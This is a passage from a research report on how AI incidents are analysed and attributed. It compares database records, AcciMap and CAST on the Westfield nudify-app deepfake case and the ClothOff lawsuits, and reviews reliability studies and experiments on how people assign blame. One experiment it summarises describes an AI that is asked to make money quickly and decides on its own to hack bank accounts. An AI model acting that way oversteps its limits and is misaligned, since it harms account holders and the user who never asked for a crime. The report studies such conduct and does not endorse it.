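- Lawmakers require the companies to act on that information.

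The table also omits the boy's parents, although the first lawsuit seeks compensation from them too. They could have supervised his phone, so a second analyst might well add a row for them, which would probably contain two more unknowns.

### Comparing the results

| | AIID record | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing actors covered | 2: the boys and the app's developers | 13 roles | 10 roles: nine controllers and the boy |
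| Factors found | 0, though the MIT taxonomy adds one main cause | 13, plus 5 open questions | 8, plus 10 open questions |
| Share documented | 24 of 24 entries | 8 of 18 (44%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Preventive measures | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Use for enforcement | The name of an app to pursue | Gaps in the law, and steps that cost the police evidence | Which companies could cut the app off without knowing its operator |

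The database record has the highest documented share because it covers only facts that newspapers can report. Even so, in early 2024 two of its 24 entries, the app and its developers, were based on a claim that a lawyer had qualified with "possibly". The other two percentages depend partly on how many questions the analyst chose to ask. Deleting the five unknowns from the AcciMap would make the analysis worse but raise its documented share from 44% to 62%.

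The AcciMap covers more roles than the CAST, mainly because it includes regulators and separates the school from the district and the boy from the students who stayed quiet. Most of its measures assign one action to one party, while the CAST measures more often concern information passed between two parties, such as complaints or test results. Both lists include a private way for students to report and a legal duty for companies. This overlap is only mildly encouraging because the same person wrote both lists.

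For enforcement, the record is more useful than either diagram because it gives a lawyer a name to search for, "Clothoff". This advantage is limited, because the app's page in the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists only Westfield. An older version of the AIID record for the Issaquah case, *Male student allegedly used AI to generate nude photos of female classmates*, gives the developer as "unknown", so a search for the app wouldn't have found that case.

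The law has also begun to offer ways to act without first identifying the operator. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that in June 2026 more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school and several AI companies they could not name. Minnesota has gone further and banned companies from providing nudification tools. The AI company xAI challenged the ban, but a federal judge refused to block it in September 2026 (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). Both the AcciMap and the CAST lead to a duty of this general kind on companies, but nothing in the AIID record does.

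### What the operator's name changed

In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the alleged operator of ClothOff. According to Indicator, the defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and two siblings from Minsk, Belarus, whom The Guardian had linked to the app. India Weekly reports that the suit also names Telegram as a nominal defendant because it hosted bots that gave access to the app.

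This is probably the same girl who brought the first Westfield suit. Vogt represents the plaintiff in both suits and told Indicator that his client had first sued a classmate. New Jersey 101.5 places her in Union County, which includes Westfield. Reports differ on whether she was 14 or 15 at the time. The Manis are not involved in either suit.

Her lawyers allege that the company offered the app without the safeguards needed to prevent sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025). ClothOff told Fox News that making such images of children with its service was "technically impossible", and that it blocked attempts involving minors or people who had not consented. New Jersey 101.5 reports that ClothOff advertised itself as a tool to "undress anyone". No court ruling on these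 claims has been reported.

If the second suit does concern Westfield, the counts change as follows:

| | Spring 2024 | With the 2025 allegations |
|---|---|---|
| AIID record | 24 entries | 1 entry more specific, and up to 4 new ones |
| AcciMap | 8 documented, 5 inferred, 5 unknown | 11 documented, 3 inferred, 5 unknown |
| CAST | 6 documented, 2 inferred, 10 unknown | 8 documented, 1 inferred, 11 unknown |

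Editors of the AIID record could replace "Developers of Clothoff" with the company's name and add the two siblings as alleged developers. Under the current rules, they could also list the company as a deployer and Telegram as an implicated system. They had made none of these changes by December 2026.

In the AcciMap, factors 4 and 18 are now documented, because we have a specific allegation about this app's safeguards and a description of how little skill the app takes to use. Telegram gets a new box but no arrow, because nobody has shown that the boy used one of its bots. In the CAST, the operator's missing check is now documented. A new row for Telegram lists its role in providing access as documented and what it knew as unknown.

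All the original unknowns remain. The lawsuit includes a ClothOff advertisement from TikTok, but the ad dates from November 2023, a month after the school learned of the pictures, so it can't show how the boy found the app. The model is still unidentified, which matters because a victim who can identify a model's maker may be able to sue it. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that plaintiffs in another case have added the model maker Stability AI as a defendant.

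The name is more useful for getting evidence. The girl's lawyers could demand the company's records through the court, including those about its hosts and payment companies. But they first have to bring the defendants to court, and Indicator expects the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle. San Francisco's city attorney, who has sued the operators of 22 nudify services, told Indicator that eight defendants had been served and two had settled. Suing the students had also produced little evidence. Vogt said that because the claims involved child pornography laws, people invoked their right not to incriminate themselves, and it became "extremely difficult" to learn anything from anybody.

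Italy's privacy authority blocked ClothOff in October 2025, and New Jersey 101.5 reports that X, Discord, Google and YouTube have banned it. These measures could have protected other girls without a court first deciding who ran the app, but they came too late for the girls in Westfield.

In the suit, the girl's lawyers allege that several other nudify apps use ClothOff's API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's service. This allegation would change the diagrams more than the company's name does. Neither the AcciMap nor the CAST includes a second nudify company behind the first, because in spring 2024 there was no reason to suspect one. If the allegation is right, an analyst who identifies the app in another school's case may have found only a reseller.

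## How reliable the two approaches are

One analyst drew both diagrams of the Westfield case. Reliability is how consistently other analysts would get the same results from the same evidence, and whether the first analyst would get them again a month later. Validity is how accurate the results are. Nobody has a complete list of an accident's true causes, so researchers usually test validity by comparing an analysis with one made by experts.

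If analysts disagree about whether something contributed to an incident, at least one of them must be wrong, but they can agree and still be wrong, for example if they share a false assumption about a model's training.

### Thirty analysts and one collision

For *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, researchers trained 30 people with safety-related jobs and had them analyse the Uber collision in Tempe. Each participant spent an hour on each of three methods (AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet) and repeated the analyses four weeks later, for 180 hours of analysis across the group. The researchers compared each participant's first attempt with their second. They also compared the second attempts of ten experienced participants with one another, for 360 comparisons in total.

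Each comparison treats one analysis as a prediction of another. A hit (H) is a choice that appears in both. A false alarm (FA) appears only in the first and a miss (M) only in the second. A correct rejection (CR) is an option that neither includes. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The researchers counted about 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. For example, 37 factors allow 1,332 possible arrows between them. If two analysts each draw 30 arrows and 10 of them match, their score for the arrows would be about 0.32.

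| | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| First task | Place 37 factors on eight levels | Match 17 factors to the controls and feedback in a diagram |
| Second task | Draw links between the factors | Classify each factor as a type of control or feedback failure |
| Same analyst, four weeks apart (MCC) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Different analysts (MCC) | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Different analysts, hit rate on first task | 0.57 | 0.61 |
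| Different analysts, hit rate on second task | 0.27 | 0.56 |

AcciNet scored 0.48 for the same analyst and 0.34 for different analysts. All of these correlations are weak to moderate. Different analysts agreed more with each other when using CAST than when using the other two methods, and the difference was statistically significant.

Participants placed factors on AcciMap's levels fairly consistently, but only four of the 30 reproduced their own links between factors at a moderate to high rate a month later. This is a serious weakness, because the links are what an AcciMap adds to a list of factors. It is also another reason to trust the links in the Westfield AcciMap less than the factors.

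CAST scored better partly because its participants had an easier task. They had fewer than half as many factors to deal with, and they chose from a short list of failure types instead of more than a thousand possible arrows. The researchers suspect that the ready-made control structure and the simple list of failures helped. They suggest CAST for people working alone or in small teams, which is reasonable if a good control structure already exists.

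CAST users agreed with each other as well as they agreed with their own earlier analyses, which looks odd. This may be because the two scores come from different groups, as the comparison between analysts used only the second attempts of the ten experienced participants. Most of the 30 participants were also new to the methods. Eight reported medium or high expertise in AcciMap and two in CAST, so specialists might do better.

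### Do practitioners match the experts?

The validity results are no better. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared participants' analyses with an expert's, using the same three methods and procedure. All three methods did moderately well, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

AcciMap showed the same weakness in a hospital setting. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice* (Salmon, King and colleagues, 2023), 67 healthcare practitioners in Queensland used it to analyse a medication incident. Compared with the experts, they were good at placing factors on levels but only moderately good at identifying links.

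An expert analysis is a useful reference, but the experts also had to judge which factors led to which, so a beginner who draws a different causal link may occasionally be right.

### When analysts have to find the factors themselves

These studies did not test whether analysts can work out who was involved, which is the hardest part of analysing an incident with hidden actors. In the reliability study, the researchers gave participants the complete list of factors, 37 for AcciMap and 17 for CAST, so that differences in what people found would not obscure differences between the methods. They also supplied the ActorMap and the control structure. An analyst of the Westfield case, by contrast, has to decide whether a payment company was involved and what to write if nobody knows.

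The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structures or investigated the collision themselves. The agreement scores are therefore probably close to the best that similar analysts could achieve on a case like the office picture.

A comparison of published studies comes closer to real conditions. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The analysts had selected their own factors. The causal factors in the two STAMP studies overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap studies by 38%. The workshop produced the same ranking, but each figure here comes from a single pair of studies, and one unusually careful or careless team could have changed it considerably.

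As a test of validity, Filho and colleagues also compared the factors found with each method, and the overlap was as low as 8%. Some of that difference is intended, because the two methods direct analysts to different kinds of factor. The figure doesn't show which analysts were wrong, but it does mean that someone who reads only one kind of analysis may miss most of what the other contains.

Igene and colleagues had three independent teams use AcciMap. According to the summary in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, the teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. Even if the second team's 31 links included all 15 of the first team's, the two teams would have shared fewer than half of the links they drew between them.

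The teams agreed more about factors close to the event than about organisational ones. Igene and colleagues assessed this qualitatively and did not calculate a coefficient. The difference is still the most worrying result for incidents with unidentified upstream actors, because upstream actors are mostly organisations. Analysts seem to agree least about the part of the diagram that is supposed to justify using a systemic method.

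Rismani and colleagues advise having several analysts work separately and compare their lists, which partly solves the problem. Merging the lists will add real factors that one person missed, but also everyone's mistakes. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that "aggregating noise produces more of it". A team would do better to investigate a factor that only one analyst found before accepting it.

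### Why investigators stop where they do

Analysts can also disagree because they stop tracing causes at different points. Any chain of causes could be traced back indefinitely, so every investigator needs a stop rule, a way of deciding that the explanation has gone far enough.

Rasmussen gave the example of a house fire caused by a short circuit. People accept this explanation where houses are wooden and open wiring is common, but where houses are brick, they ask why the fuse didn't blow. The Human Diver's *Why Investigations Stop Where They Stop* (2026), an article for scuba divers, retells the example to argue that people stop looking once an explanation seems familiar. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, consider the choice of stop rule arbitrary and conclude that investigators' assumptions about accidents largely determine which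 causes they emphasise.

For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could find a practical remedy. The Human Diver reports that this was the most common answer when the researchers asked about stop rules. The constraints that led investigators away from a full analysis were mostly organisational and had less to do with flawed thinking. These interviews, all from one country, show that the habit exists in several fields but not how common it is.

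Stopping at a practical remedy is sensible for an investigator whose job is to prevent the next accident. It becomes a problem when people read the report as a full account of the causes, or count the causes listed in many such reports and conclude that government and regulators rarely matter.

When actors are hidden, an analyst may also stop because the evidence runs out. Without records from the payment company, an analyst of the office picture may be tempted to jump to a company that is easy to name and able to act, such as an app store, even if the man in accounts found the app somewhere else. Well-known companies would then appear in many analyses partly because they are easy to name.

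Analysts can limit this damage by recording where they stopped and why. Regulators will then know to demand records if the analysis stopped for lack of evidence, and lawmakers will know that they may need to create a remedy if it stopped because there was no practical one beyond that point.

Attribution schemas also have stop rules, but their designers chose them in advance. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and recorded one main failure for each, always the one closest to the harm. For Almendralejo they chose "malicious use". They mentioned the unrestricted image tool as a contributing failure but left it out of their counts. A rule like this makes incidents easier to compare, but statistics based on it will understate the role of upstream actors.

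### Do annotators agree about the actors?

No published study seems to have measured how often two AIID editors, working separately, would enter the same developer and deployer for an incident. The nearest substitute, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), uses different definitions. It drew on 9,001 incidents from the AIID and two other databases. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 read the articles on each incident and identified who provided the AI system and who deployed it. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, repeated the work on a tenth of the incidents.

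They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters when one answer is very common. If two annotators each enter "unknown" for 90% of incidents, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their kappa is only 0.44.

Over three runs, the two models reached a kappa of 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. On 100 incidents, the larger model reached 0.92 against a human coder across all the labels. These good results suggest that people or models with clear instructions can record actors much more consistently than the accident analysts drew links. The comparison is limited, though, because the measures differ and copying a name from an article is easier than explaining an accident.

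The figures may also somewhat overstate reliability because both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes. More importantly, Allmendinger and colleagues required an exact quotation for every label and told the models to enter "unknown" if there was none. Agreement therefore shows that the coders read the articles the same way, even if the articles were wrong. Annotators reading the early news about the New Hampshire robocalls could have reached a perfect kappa by all naming Life Corporation as the source.

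Two schemas can each be reliable and still classify the same person differently. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act, under which someone who makes a deepfake to harass a colleague is a private user, not a deployer. The AIID would list the same person as a deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues also treat "scammers" as unknown because it is only a category, whereas AIID editors now enter it as the deployer. Counts of unknown deployers would therefore differ between the two schemas even if every annotator followed the rules perfectly.

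Their codebook does handle hidden actors better than the AIID's fields in one respect. Coders mark each actor as named, described or unknown, where "described" means a specific party that the article doesn't name, such as "a US regional bank". They also record who supplied the component that failed. Such a record could at least include many of the actors behind a nudify app.

### Agreement about causes

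Annotators agree less when they classify why an incident happened. Jiao and colleagues had two people separately code a sample of 150 incidents. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the main failure. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

Distinguishing improper from malicious use was among the hardest tasks, yet the right remedy for a missing safeguard depends on what the operator intended. The account of Almendralejo is unclear about the tool, which it first describes as a commercial "nudification" application and later as a general-purpose image tool.

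Better records may make classification more reliable. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports that engineers sorted 156 failures of a working AI service into four kinds of root cause. A second labelling of 31 of these failures agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.89. The engineers were classifying production incidents instead of news stories, but they also had only four broad categories to choose from, so access to records may explain only part of the difference.

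Some annotation rules produce agreement without adding evidence. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) had two people code 499 incidents and discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. If a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, the coders assumed the worst case. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, for example, they treated this as the wrong decision.

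The GMF taxonomy carries a similar risk. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) advises annotators to consult earlier incidents when a report contains little technical detail. This is a reasonable way to form a guess, and annotators can mark the result as "potential". But annotators who consult the same incidents will tend to make the same guess, and mistakes in the old labels could spread to the new ones.

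Coverage is also poor. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by the database's editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, counts 214 incidents with labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 with GMF labels, little more than a quarter each of the more than 750 incidents then in the database. The database has grown considerably since, and a pattern in the labelled incidents may not hold for the rest.

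Very little is known about how many errors come from the news reports themselves. Paeth and colleagues consider uncertainty unavoidable when the evidence consists of incomplete third-party reports. They describe journalists combining separate events into one story, and articles about self-driving car crashes that lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another. But they don't estimate how often a record is wrong. That would require comparing a sample of records with court files or investigators' reports, and nobody seems to have done this for the AIID's actor fields.

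### A study that could settle the comparison

Researchers could test both approaches by giving independent teams the same incidents with and without information about the upstream actors. They would start with perhaps eight thoroughly investigated incidents and prepare four versions of each incident's file.

| Version | What the researchers remove | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | A completed investigation |
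| No names | The names of upstream actors, but not their records | Unnamed actors |
| No records | Upstream actors' internal records and interviews, but not their names | Opaque actors |
| No trace | Every mention of one upstream actor | An unsuspected actor |

Each team would use AcciMap, CAST or the AIID's fields, and no team would see the same incident twice. With three teams for every combination, there would be 288 analyses. No team would receive a list of factors or a finished control structure.

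A separate panel would read the full files beforehand and list who contributed and how, in plain sentences that favour neither accident method. The researchers could then measure:

- how far teams with the same version agree;
- how many of the panel's upstream actors and factors they find;
- how many of their claims the full file contradicts or fails to support;
- whether they notice that something is missing;
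- how many of their recommendations still make sense to someone who has read the full file.

Omissions and false claims need separate scores. A short database record would look excellent on accuracy alone, because an empty field is never false. Counting only the factors that were right would likewise favor a diagram full of guesses.

If AcciMap and CAST teams do almost as well without names as with the full case file, but much worse without records, the methods are useful when actors are unnamed and weak when their records are unavailable. The Equifax and Westfield cases suggest this, but neither was a controlled test. If teams make more false claims when they have less information, the methods encourage guessing, and a short record may be better for poorly documented incidents. If teams disagree just as much when they have the full file, training analysts would be more urgent than identifying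 actors.

Such a study would have to prevent people from recognising the incidents. Most safety specialists know the Uber collision and would recognise it even with Uber's name removed. Language models could do hundreds of analyses cheaply, but they may have been trained on published cases. Unpublished investigations would reduce both problems, if companies or regulators were willing to share them.

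For some incidents, the researchers could give teams documents from different dates instead of removing text. The New Hampshire robocalls would suit this well, because one team could work from the attorney general's announcement of 22 January and another from the FCC's final order.

The choice of incidents would still favour the accident methods, because a full file exists only if somebody obtained the evidence. The operators of nudify apps rarely leave that much evidence, so teams would probably do worse on the office picture than on any incident the researchers could include.

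## Explaining a harm and assigning responsibility for it

Even if such a study found both approaches reliable, people would still disagree about which to use, because someone trying to prevent more fake pictures needs different things from an analysis than someone seeking compensation for one.

### The case for looking past the culprit

The best argument for a systemic analysis is that prevention can begin before anyone is arrested. O'Reilly's *Balancing Accountability and Learning*, a chapter from a book on human error, describes accidents as the result of several factors, each necessary and "only jointly sufficient". If so, removing any one factor would have prevented the harm, and an analyst needs to find only one that a known company can change. In practice, factors are rarely strictly necessary, since a nudify app that loses its web host may find another. Still, in the New Hampshire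 case, the telecoms regulator told a carrier to stop carrying illegal robocalls before it knew who had ordered them.

Punishment is also a poor remedy for some failures. *The problems that accountability can't fix* (2025), a blog post, gives the example of OceanGate, whose submersible imploded in 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic. The company's chief executive, who died on board, was risking his own life, so the threat of punishment would have given him little more reason to be careful. The argument doesn't apply to the operator of a nudify app, whose own safety isn't at risk and who might well be deterred by the threat of prison.

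Blame can make evidence harder to get, too. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the reported responses in 6,893 entries from incident databases, with one category for avoidance and denial. They argue, in STAMP's terms, that denial blocks or delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need. They did not test whether the threat of a lawsuit makes companies deny more, but the lawyer who sued over the New Jersey pictures found that people invoked their right not to incriminate themselves.

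### Does a wider view let people off?

Critics of systemic analysis say that it spreads responsibility until nobody is held responsible for the harm. The Westfield AcciMap has 13 contributing roles, so anyone who filled one can point to the other twelve. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists this kind of diffusion, within and between organisations, among the conditions that prevent accountability for AI, along with shifting blame onto end users or the AI system itself.

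Defenders reply that the diagram only shows how widely responsibility was already spread. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when several parties contribute to a decision one after another, and each contribution matters, responsibility must sometimes fall on more than one of them. This result concerns a single joint decision, but a web host and an app's operator make separate decisions, so the proof supports the defenders only by analogy.

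People can still be punished when a disaster has many contributors. Within about six months of the Sewol ferry disaster, the authorities had charged 399 people and imprisoned 154 of them. Kee, Jun and colleagues drew an AcciMap of the disaster in *A Systemic Analysis of South Korea Sewol Ferry Accident* and saw a culture of blame and punishment in its aftermath. But the South Korean authorities could find the people they charged. Critics who worry that nobody will be held responsible have a stronger case when most of the contributors are hidden, because the few who are known can truthfully say that they played a small part.

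Those few are often large, well-known companies, so a second criticism is that analysts pick on firms because they are visible. An analyst can reasonably write recommendations for such a firm, as long as they don't infer from its ability to prevent the next incident that it helped cause this one. They can make the recommendation and still mark the company's contribution to this picture as unknown. Critics can still fairly object that well-known firms then bear the burden of prevention, while a small host that welcomes such apps escapes attention.

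### The case for naming actors

A victim who wants compensation needs a defendant, and a regulator needs somebody to fine, so identifying a contributing factor isn't enough for either. A researcher who suspects that one supplier is behind forty incidents needs to find the same name in all forty records. In the Westfield comparison, the database record was more useful for enforcement than either diagram because it gave lawyers the name of an app.

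The usual criticism is that when a record has a field for names, the inquiry ends if no one can be named. Once an editor has entered "scammers", the record looks finished, and nothing in it prompts anyone to ask how the scammers got their tool. Richards and colleagues found that even identified parties often give no formal response.

Supporters can reply that "unknown" is better than a guess, and that a large number of unknowns is an argument for a reporting duty. This is a good reply if readers can tell whether anyone tried to identify the missing actor, but the AIID's labels don't show this.

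### An experiment with a missing culprit

Both sides make assumptions about how people assign blame, and two recent studies tested some of them. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 American adults with university degrees acted as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 sets of answers.

In one case, a fan uses an AI tool and several older programs to clone an influencer's voice, and shares the recordings on a forum. In each, she seems to be begging for rescue from kidnappers. An anonymous scammer plays one to her husband, who sends $100,000 without calling her to check. The police never find the scammer or learn which program made the recording he heard. The couple sue the fan and the company behind the AI tool.

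The mock jurors divided 100% of the fault among the couple, the fan, the company and the AI system. They could not assign any to the scammer, although he had committed the fraud. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues designed the facts to suggest about 20% of the fault for the couple the scammer had deceived, 80% for the fan and nothing for the company, and the average answers in the second round came close to this. The experiment can't show whether leaving the scammer off the list raised the couple's share, because no version let the jurors blame him. Adding him for half the jurors would be an easy way to find out.

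In one group of 52 second-round juror answers to this case, 44 assigned the company no fault. This is modest evidence against the idea that people blame firms just because they are visible. It is only modest because the jurors had read that no evidence linked the company's tool to the call, whereas a real jury might have to settle that question itself.

Across the four cases, 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. When they could no longer blame the AI, its share often went to somebody other than the company, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". One participant, judging a case about a leaked manuscript, first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI as an option, the participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. The company would have had 55% if it had absorbed the AI's share. Under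 a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would get $75,000 for a $100,000 loss instead of $90,000.

By this strict standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had faulted the AI (73%), and in 40 of those 71 at least some of it went to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a lenient standard, which allows the AI's share to go to the other three in proportion to the fault they already had. By that standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The strict figure is relevant only to someone who thinks a company should answer for everything its AI does.

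Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant who is partly at fault, even if the others have no money. The rule would have helped the couple only if the jury had found the company at least slightly at fault. It also doesn't help when all the blame falls on the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

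### An experiment with a remote culprit

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. In another version, the user orders the hacking. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss.

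Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story in their fourth experiment, which had 159 participants. In the basic version, the developer had not done enough safety testing. In the other version, the developer had learned from its tests that the AI could help attack banks and released it anyway.

| Average causal rating | User asks only for money | User orders the hacking |
|---|---|---|
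| User, in the earlier experiment without a developer | 51 | 82 |
| User, with a developer in the story | 38 | 86 |
| AI system, with a developer in the story | 73 | 54 |
| Developer | 82 | 78 |

These ratings partly support the critics' fear of diffusion. Adding a careless developer significantly reduced the rating of the user who had meant no harm, but not that of the user who had ordered a crime. The man in accounts is much more like the second user, so mentioning the app's operator and the web host would probably not excuse him in most people's eyes.

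In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The well-meaning user's rating fell to 25, although participants learned nothing new about what he had done. Drawing one box as two on a diagram may therefore change how readers judge everyone else on it. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because the experiments had different participants and the stories with a developer differed in other details.

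The story named the user but not the developer, yet participants rated the developer as a major cause. An unnamed actor can still be blamed if people know what it did. In the story, investigators had established what the developer did, which nobody can do for an opaque actor.

People's idea of a cause also seems to differ from the one used in an AcciMap. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, participants gave him the highest causal rating. Yet they put the likelihood of the loss at 59 out of 100 without him and 29 without the developer. An arrow on an AcciMap means that the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, so by these answers the developer would get an arrow and the user might not. Perhaps participants thought that somebody else would have misused such an AI sooner or later. A jury that judged causes as these participants did could find an AcciMap unconvincing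 even if it accepted every fact on it.

### Recording each kind of responsibility separately

Responsibility modelling is a method for recording causes and liability together without treating them as the same thing. It starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which comes from *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, turned the sentence into a diagram with four kinds of responsibility:

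- *Role* responsibility is having a task or duty.
- *Causal* responsibility is having helped to bring something about.
- *Legal* responsibility is being liable to pay, obey an order or face punishment.
- *Moral* responsibility is deserving blame or praise.

An AI system can have the first two kinds but not the others. A third of the mock jurors did not make this distinction.

The analysts list the actors, their tasks and what they produce or use, then draw arrows labelled with the kind of responsibility. Next they go through the tasks with prompts such as "missing", "late", "overloaded" and "misassigned". After an accident, they change the labels to fit the findings. In the model of the Uber collision in Tempe, for example, the driving system's task "warning of collision" becomes "(late) warning of collision", and the label on its arrow changes from a role to a cause.

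Ryan and colleagues also put the Tempe findings in a table, part of which reads as follows:

| Finding | Actor | Causal contribution | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention to the road | The operator | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of the operator | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Automatic braking switched off | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Lack of state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |

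"Not tested" is a useful entry. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, so no court ruled on its civil liability. A reader who saw only the last column would think the operator alone had caused the crash. Ryan and colleagues warn that human operators can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for AI behaviour they had little part in creating.

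The method can include unnamed actors. Ryan and colleagues entered Uber as an institution because public sources did not identify the employees who made each decision. A second model covers an AI tool that predicts complications of diabetes. Many unknown clinic staff had entered the tool's training data over the years, and the diagram shows them as "Clinical Staff (1..N)", meaning one or more people. This notation would also suit the chatbot whose hidden instructions may come from one company or three.

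The model is weakest on moral responsibility. Ryan and colleagues had no firm criteria for assigning it and concede that such judgements may be highly subjective. They also don't weigh causal contributions against each other. Their Tempe model relies on a full official investigation, and they were building the diabetes tool themselves, so neither example shows how well the method works when evidence is missing.

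### One record for both purposes

The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues proposed in July 2026 is a good starting point for a combined record. The reporter describes the suspected contributing factors and ticks boxes such as "user behaviour", "governance or policy gaps" and "unknown". The receiving body gives each incident an ID, which links the first report to later ones. The reporter must mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, and has the same options for the number of people affected and the economic damage.

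The template leaves less room for uncertainty about the AI system. The fields for the model's name and version have no "unknown" box and are marked with asterisks, presumably because they are required. Sidhu and colleagues include the system's identity among the things that a reporter can reasonably provide at the start, but few victims can provide it then, although most companies can. The template also has no separate field for the developer, the deployer or any other company, although reporters can state their own role.

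Three additions could help: listing actors by role when their names are unknown, labelling every factor with a confidence level, and revising both the roles and the labels when somebody identifies an actor. Suppose the office's IT staff file a first report the morning after the picture appears. A month later, the police examine the laptop of the man in accounts and find that he had downloaded and run a model that somebody else had retrained to make nude images, and had never used an app.

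| Role | Factor | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the picture | Turned her portrait into a fake nude | Known | Known: the man in accounts |
| Sender | Posted it in the group chat | Known | Known: the same man |
| App operator | Offered a tool with no check for consent | Estimated | Withdrawn: he used no app |
| Web host | Kept the app online | Estimated | Withdrawn |
| Payment company | Took payment for the app | Unknown | Withdrawn |
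| Model maker | Released a model that could make nude images | Unknown | Withdrawn: the original could not |
| Retrainer | Changed the model so that it could | Not listed | Known, but unnamed |
| Model-sharing site | Offered the changed model for download | Not listed | Known: site named |

This is a hard test because both estimates turn out to be wrong. The roles were still useful, since they gave the IT staff four kinds of company to ask about, and the follow-up identifies a site that a regulator could approach. But two of the six original roles belonged to one man, so counting the roles would have overestimated the number of people. A note that two roles may belong to the same party would prevent this.

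Each condition needs two confidence labels, one for whether it existed and one for whether it contributed to the harm. A single "estimated" doesn't tell the reader which is in doubt. An analyst can be sure that a condition existed but unsure whether it contributed, as with the missing state law in the Westfield case. Here, apps with no check for consent certainly existed, but the man had not used one.

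Revision was the most valuable addition because it removed four factors and added two. The withdrawn entries should stay visible, with a date and a reason, so that anyone who relied on the first report can see what changed. A separate column for legal outcomes, like the one in the Tempe table, would read "not tested" for everyone until a court ruled.

### What a combined record would cost

The most obvious drawback is the time this would take editors. If checking each factor took ten minutes and each incident had eight factors, the 148 incidents that AIID editors added between May and July 2026 would have needed almost 200 extra hours. Follow-ups would take more time, and somebody has to notice when they are needed. The police have little reason to tell a database's editors what they found on a laptop, and the Equifax suspects' names came out more than two years after the breach. It would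 be more realistic to keep full records for a random sample of incidents and short records for the rest.

Defamation is a more serious risk for a small organisation. A record that names a web host as an "estimated" contributor to a sexual image of a real woman could harm an innocent company. The label may not protect the database, because in many countries repeating somebody else's defamatory claim can be defamatory. The safest rule is to publish a name only when good evidence supports both the company's involvement and what it did, and to list estimated contributors only by role. Editors could keep suspected names in a private file for investigators, although a court might order them to hand it over. However, companies that hide their conduct well would also keep their names out of the public record.

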